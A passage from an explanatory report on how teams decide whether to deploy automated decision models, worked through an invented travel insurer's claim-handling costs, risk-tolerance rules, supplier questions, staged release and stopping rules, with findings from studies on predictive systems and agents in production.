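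The government has since begun to act on these problems. A consortium chaired by BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, launched in June 2026. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different assurance roles need, and map the information that providers need from their clients. techUK expects this work to lead to professional certification, probably starting with AI auditors. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The National Physical Laboratory also leads a new Centre for AI Measurement, which techUK's *One year on* links to the fund's objectives.

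Certifying auditors would help customers find competent ones, but a competent auditor can still have incomplete information or a narrow brief. The company under audit usually pays the auditor, which gives it influence over both. Before relying on a report, a deployer should find out which version the auditor tested, on what data, against what definition of failure, and what the developer withheld. Most organisations won't get these answers through the new US state audit laws, because those laws apply to large developers of the most powerful models, not to most deployers.

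## How should a team decide whether to deploy?

Standards and regulators usually don't set an acceptable error rate, so the team has to decide on one. It helps to take the questions in order, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. For example, if no data could support the task, the size of the test set doesn't matter.

The example is an invented travel insurer that receives 100,000 claims a year. It is considering using a model from an outside supplier to read each claim and decide whether to pay it.

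### The task and who bears its errors

The insurer's staff get 2% of claims wrong, at a cost of £200 per error. The model got 40 of 4,000 test claims wrong, or 1%. But two of its errors were refusals to pay for emergency treatment abroad, and each would have left a customer with a £20,000 hospital bill. Staff avoid such errors because they phone the hospital before refusing a medical claim.

The insurer has to count these costs even when someone else bears them. In its own accounts, a wrongful refusal looks like a saving. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes Michigan's MIDAS system, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. The state took two years to clear one of the people accused, and he had to file for bankruptcy, a loss the agency would have missed if it had counted only its own costs.

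Some uses also need a stronger justification than others. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) requires more where the consequences are severe, where the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity, and where people can't go elsewhere. For example, travellers can choose between insurers before a trip, but after breaking a leg they can't switch to another insurer for that claim.

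### Can prediction do the task?

Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or data-driven caused harm by failing. Some of these products attempted impossible tasks. No model can infer criminality from a face, because there is no plausible link between the two. Predicting where crime will occur fails in practice because police data reflect who reports crimes and where officers patrol, and no accurate record of all crimes exists. More data of the same kind would not help. The cases show how products fail but not how often, since nobody counted the products that worked.

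The insurer's task passes this test because an expert can check each decision against the policy. It would be different if the insurer wanted to predict which customers will commit fraud next year and refuse to cover them. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to this practice, which they call predictive optimisation and define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about them on that basis.

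- An accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. A court that sets high bail because it expects someone to reoffend may make reoffending more likely.
- Developers often predict a substitute for what matters. One health programme predicted patients' costs instead of their needs.
- The training data may come from a different population.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict by any method.
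- The system may work worse for some groups, and technical corrections leave the causes in place.
- People may have no way to contest a decision. A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, in many cases because of incorrect data.
- People adapt to the system. One proposed score for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed young.

Wang and colleagues checked each objection against eight applications, including tools for bail, hiring and lending, and found at least partial evidence in all 56 combinations. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can answer the objections. Much of the evidence is circumstantial, and they chose the eight applications because they were consequential, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the count. Still, a team can use the objections as a list of questions before it builds anything.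 Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose a similar set of questions in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*.

Defenders of prediction reply that some decisions require only a good prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a good forecast is enough because carrying one does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real policy problem this simple.

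A stronger reply comes from comparisons between experts and statistical rules, which Recht (2025) reviews in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. In one analysis of 136 predictions, the rules were clearly more accurate in 46%, about as accurate in 48% and clearly less accurate in under 6%. The rules can be very simple. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner in Illinois 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the points. His totals predicted behaviour on parole at least as well as two prison psychiatrists did.

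Recht argues that the comparison favours rules almost by definition, because it allows only a few outcomes, uses machine-readable data and judges everyone on average. He also warns that such tools can erode expertise.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Recht's evidence shows that a rule usually predicts at least as well as an expert with the same data, while Wang and colleagues doubt that acting on the prediction helps. Recht's evidence supports replacing an expert's prediction with a rule's. A team that introduces prediction where nobody used it before also has to show that the resulting decisions are better.

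A narrower worry is that arbitrary modelling choices decide people's futures. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 field experiment in selective college admissions, found that decisions did not systematically depend on which of two models' scores the reviewers saw. The researchers say this result does not answer the broader objections.

### What is the realistic alternative?

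The usual alternative to deploying a model is keeping the present process, and a team has to measure both in the same way. Suppose the insurer's 2% error rate for staff came from customer complaints and the model's 1% from expert review. The true rate for staff would probably be higher than 2%, since customers rarely complain about being overpaid.

A team could also spend the money on more staff. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares this with improving the model. Suppose an employment agency wants to find the fifth of jobseekers who will be out of work longest. Its model explains 25% of the variation in outcomes, and its staff can interview 20% of jobseekers. According to the paper's formula, the agency would find 44% of the people it is looking for. A model that explains 45% of the variation would raise this to 54%, while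 doubling the number of interviews with the old model would raise it to 69%.

A similar pattern appeared in data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. The best choice still depends on what each improvement costs. The study's measure also treats an unnecessary interview as harmless, so it does not suit decisions that impose a burden.

Sometimes the alternative is to give aid to whole units, such as schools, rather than to selected individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a model by Shirali and colleagues in which selecting individuals works better only if inequality between units is low and the budget is high.

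### What the errors would cost

The insurer can let the model decide most claims and send the ones it is least sure about to staff. The expected cost of errors in a year is then

$$L = N\big[\,p\,(1-c)\,k + r\,h\,k_h\,\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of claims, $p$ is the model's error rate, $c$ is the share of its errors that fall among the claims sent to staff, and $k$ is the average cost of a model error. Staff receive a share $r$ of the claims and get a share $h$ of those wrong, at a cost of $k_h$ each.

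Because 5% of the model's errors cost £20,000 and the rest cost £200, $k$ is £1,190. If the model decides every claim, its 1,000 errors cost £1.19 million. If staff decide every claim, they make twice as many errors, but these cost £400,000. If staff take just the 10% of claims where the model's confidence is lowest, and these contain 70% of the model's errors, the 300 remaining model errors cost £357,000 and the 200 staff errors cost £40,000, for a total of £397,000.

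That is £3,000 better than the present system, a difference too small to rely on. Labour makes a larger difference. Each claim takes six minutes of staff time at £30 an hour, which adds up to £300,000 a year. With the model, staff time would cost £30,000 and the software and its monitoring £60,000, a saving of £210,000. The model is therefore cheaper overall as long as errors cost less than £610,000.

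| Assumption | Cost of errors | Cheaper on errors alone? | Cheaper with labour included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimates | £397,000 | Barely | Yes |
| The model gets 1.3% of claims wrong (upper 95% bound) | £504,000 | No | Yes |
| Staff get 5% of the referred claims wrong | £457,000 | No | Yes |
| Severe errors are at their own upper 95% bound | £1,035,000 | No | No |
| Both severe test errors were among the referred claims | £100,000 | Yes | Yes |
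| One of them was | £595,000 | No | Barely |
| Neither was | £1,090,000 | No | No |

Once labour is included, only the number of severe errors that get past staff can reverse the decision. This is also the number the insurer knows least about, because it has seen just two severe errors. The estimate of £397,000 assumes that staff would receive 70% of severe errors, but the insurer hasn't yet checked whether they would have received none, one or both of the two in the test. It can start by looking up how confident the model was on those two claims, which takes a few minutes, although two cases are too few to establish the true share.

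### How much risk is tolerable?

Teams commonly use four rules to decide how much risk to accept. Under *expected cost*, they choose the option with the lowest expected total. Under *no worse than the present system*, they accept a new system only if its risk is no greater than the old one's. A *hard limit* forbids more than a stated amount of severe harm, whatever the benefits. *As low as reasonably practicable*, a principle from British safety law, requires a team to keep reducing a risk until the next safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth.

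These rules lead to different decisions about sending 10% of claims to staff. Suppose the insurer's hard limit is ten severe errors a year, or one per 10,000 claims.

| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Accept | The total is £487,000, compared with £700,000 now |
| No worse than the present system | Unclear | There are 500 errors instead of 2,000, but 15 severe ones instead of none |
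| Hard limit | Refuse | The expected 15 severe errors exceed the limit |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Not yet | A cheap further safeguard exists |

The further safeguard is to give staff all 8,000 medical claims, which costs £24,000 in staff time and should prevent severe errors worth £300,000. The policy caps all other claims at £1,500, so an error on them cannot cost £20,000. The insurer can therefore meet its hard limit without estimating a tiny failure rate. The remaining route to severe harm is that a customer might file a hospital bill under lost baggage.

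| Arrangement | Claims decided by staff | Cost of errors | Staff and software | Total | Expected severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide everything | 100,000 | £400,000 | £300,000 | £700,000 | 0 |
| The model decides everything | 0 | £1,190,000 | £60,000 | £1,250,000 | 50 |
| Staff take the least confident 10% | 10,000 | £397,000 | £90,000 | £487,000 | 15 |
| Staff also take all medical claims | 18,000 | £129,000 | £114,000 | £243,000 | close to 0 |

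The last row assumes that no medical claims are among the least confident 10%. If some are, staff have less to do.

The rules can still lead to different decisions about this safer arrangement. Suppose the model would refuse 8,000 claims a year, and reviewing all the refusals would cost £24,000 and correct errors worth £16,000. Under the expected-cost rule, the team would skip the review because it costs more than it saves. The British principle would probably require it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

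Each rule also has a weakness. Minimizing expected cost can justify ruining a few customers to save many others small sums. If a team only requires the new system to be no worse than the present one, it accepts the present system's faults, and one group of customers may do worse even if the average does not. A hard limit can block a system that would prevent far more harm than it causes, particularly if the present process already exceeds the limit.

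A sensible order for the insurer is to rule out options that break the hard limit, choose the cheapest of the rest and then look for further safeguards. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, similarly distinguishes constraints that a system must never breach from preferences among the remaining actions.

### Refuse, advise, restrict or automate

The team can now choose how much authority to give the model. It should not deploy the model if the task is impossible, if a simpler alternative does better, or if no way of using the model stays within the team's hard limit. Otherwise, it can let the model advise people, decide some cases alone, or decide all of them.

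The safety of using the model to advise staff depends on what they do with its advice. Suppose the insurer's staff accept all the model's correct answers and catch 45% of its errors, about the rate at which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice in the mammography experiment. That leaves 550 errors. If staff still phone the hospital before refusing a medical claim, these errors cost £110,000. If they stop phoning because the model's advice seems certain, the errors cost £654,500, more than unaided staff errors cost now. The insurer also saves no labour, because staff still handle every claim.

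The National Academies committee notes that medical imaging models commonly advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. It says this approach does not fit many safety-critical systems, which should meet safety requirements without human intervention and be shown to do so before deployment.

Restricting the model's use can also reduce the evidence a team needs. To let the model handle medical claims, the insurer would have to show that severe errors occur less than once per 10,000 claims, which takes about 30,000 claims with no severe errors. With medical claims excluded, the decision depends mainly on ordinary errors. The model would decide 82,000 claims alone, and the arrangement would cost more than the present system only if the model got more than 3.1% of them wrong. In the test, it got about 0.35% of such claims wrong, so the error rate could be eight times higher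 in use and the arrangement would still not cost more.

Someone with the authority to say no should then accept the residual risk in writing, including the possibility of the misfiled hospital bill.

### What to ask a supplier

A team that buys a model depends on evidence it did not produce. It should ask for at least the following.

- Test results for the exact version on sale, with a count of each kind of error.
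- The source of the test data, how common each outcome was in them, and which records the supplier removed. Raji and colleagues describe a formula that Idaho used to limit disability assistance. Its developers had discarded two thirds of the records because of errors, and this came out only after a court ordered the state to disclose the formula.
- The settings used in the tests. In 2018, a civil liberties group ran Amazon's face recognition on members of the US Congress at the default setting, and it falsely matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter setting, but at least one police customer said it had not known this.
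- Failures that other customers have reported.
- The confidence score for every decision, which the insurer needs in order to send uncertain claims to staff.
- Notice of every change to the model, and time to test it.

A tool's flags can be right much less often where the outcome it predicts is rarer. According to Wang and colleagues, some US courts use a risk tool in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data. A tool might flag 60% of people who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not. If 10% of people reoffend, one in four of those flagged will do so, but if 1% reoffend, only about one in 34 will.

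The buyer therefore has to validate the model on its own cases, as the Epic sepsis results showed. Even a small sample can reveal a serious problem. If the supplier's 1% error rate holds, the model should make about five errors on 500 of the insurer's claims. It would make ten or more only about 3% of the time, so finding that many would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

The UK Home Office skipped this step when a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams. The company classed 97% of UK tests as suspicious, which should have raised doubts by itself. The Home Office began cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check the results and had not obtained an expert opinion on them.

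A contract should include performance requirements, because the law may offer little compensation. Raji and colleagues explain that in the United States, a product that does not work breaches implied warranties, but the buyer can recover only roughly the value of the sale. Under that rule, an insurer that lost £1 million because of £60,000 worth of software would still bear most of the loss.

### Silent running and staged release

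Before any release, a team can run the model silently on live cases, as the Tufts hospitals did with the sepsis model. The insurer receives about 8,300 claims a month. If staff get 2% wrong and the model gets 1% wrong, they will disagree on at most 250 claims, and a senior colleague can examine each one. The colleague should also check a random sample of the claims on which they agree, in case both are wrong.

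Silent running would also show how often hospital bills arrive under the wrong heading. It works less well for agents. If an agent tries to email a customer, the message isn't sent, so the team can't see how the agent would have handled the reply.

The next step is a staged release, in which the insurer might let the model decide a randomly chosen tenth of the eligible claims for two months. Choosing claims at random, rather than starting with the easiest, allows a fair comparison with the claims that staff still decide. This stage can reveal problems that silent running cannot, such as confusing refusal letters or a payment system that rejects the model's output. The insurer should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before it sees any results, because people who have spent months on a project will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

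### When to stop, and what voids the evidence

The insurer also needs a rule for when to stop using the model. Each month, a senior colleague could check 500 of the claims that the model decided alone. At an error rate of 0.35%, there should be about two errors. If the rule is to stop at six or more, a model that performs as expected will trigger it about once in nine years. A model whose error rate has risen to 2% will have a more than 90% chance of triggering it at each monthly check. A single severe error should also stop the model immediately.

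A team can stop using a model only if someone can take over its work. The insurer now has the equivalent of six full-time staff deciding claims, and the new arrangement needs just over one. If the others leave, nobody will be available to process the model's claims when it stops. Keeping two extra people would cost about £100,000 a year, raising the annual total from £243,000 to £343,000. If the model stopped, a backlog of about 4,000 claims would still build up each month, so the two would only give the insurer time to hire more staff. Stopping a physical machine can itself be dangerous, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

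Some events should trigger new tests even if nothing has gone wrong, because the old evidence no longer applies. If a system can modify itself, Pan and colleagues would treat every modification it keeps as a new version that has to qualify again. For the insurer, the list might include:

- a supplier update, or a change to the confidence threshold
- new policy wording
- a new product, such as winter sports cover
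- an event that changes the mix of claims, such as an airline's collapse
- a change in how staff work, such as no longer phoning hospitals.

New wording on lost baggage, for example, would not require new tests on cancelled flights.

### How teams decide in practice

This report's most detailed evidence on what teams do concerns agents. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use.

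Most teams restricted their agents. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Many released their agents to their own employees first, because errors do less damage there and experts are nearby. One team's agent could investigate software incidents and write reports for engineers, but it could not change the live system.

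Testing was less systematic. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Some had good reasons. For example, one insurance team's agent made errors that came to light only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs. Some teams also had a second model score each answer, then sent the low-scoring ones to experts along with a random sample of the rest.

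Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Many teams therefore could not show that their agent was at least as good as what it replaced. Of those that had made the comparison, 83% preferred the agent, but this is unsurprising because the survey covered agents already in use.

Model updates also caused trouble. New models could break an agent's workflow, so some teams ran an old model alongside the new one.

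The study describes what teams do but does not show which practices work. It left out abandoned projects, drew many participants from the researchers' professional networks and did not audit the systems directly. The models have also changed since 2025, and teams may now allow more steps. Still, the teams' main strategy resembles the insurer's best option, which is to limit what the model can do when it is hard to show how often it fails.

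### The cost of not deploying

Refusing or delaying deployment also has disadvantages. With the two extra staff, the insurer's best arrangement would save £357,000 a year, so each month of delay costs about £30,000. Customers are also worse off, because staff make 2,000 errors a year and the new arrangement would make about 645. Two months of silent running therefore lead to about 225 more wrong decisions than going live at once.

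The harm from delaying deployment is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people it affects. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than its cars over the same distance. If regulators had kept the cars off the road until the safety record was complete, people would have seen those crashes as ordinary accidents, not as results of the delay. But nobody could have known in advance that the cars would be safer, and a system worse than human drivers would have added crashes if given the same permission.

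The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to show that a safety-critical system is safe enough before it goes into broad use. They could still deploy it on a limited scale to gather evidence, and the committee proposes reviewing such deployments in advance, much as ethics boards review research on human subjects.

How long a team should wait depends on whether more evidence could change its decision. With medical claims excluded, the insurer's test results already leave a wide margin, so two months of silent running are mainly a check for surprises. If the model were to decide medical claims too, deploying it on the present evidence could leave the insurer £425,000 a year worse off than it is now, so a longer trial would be worth the delay.
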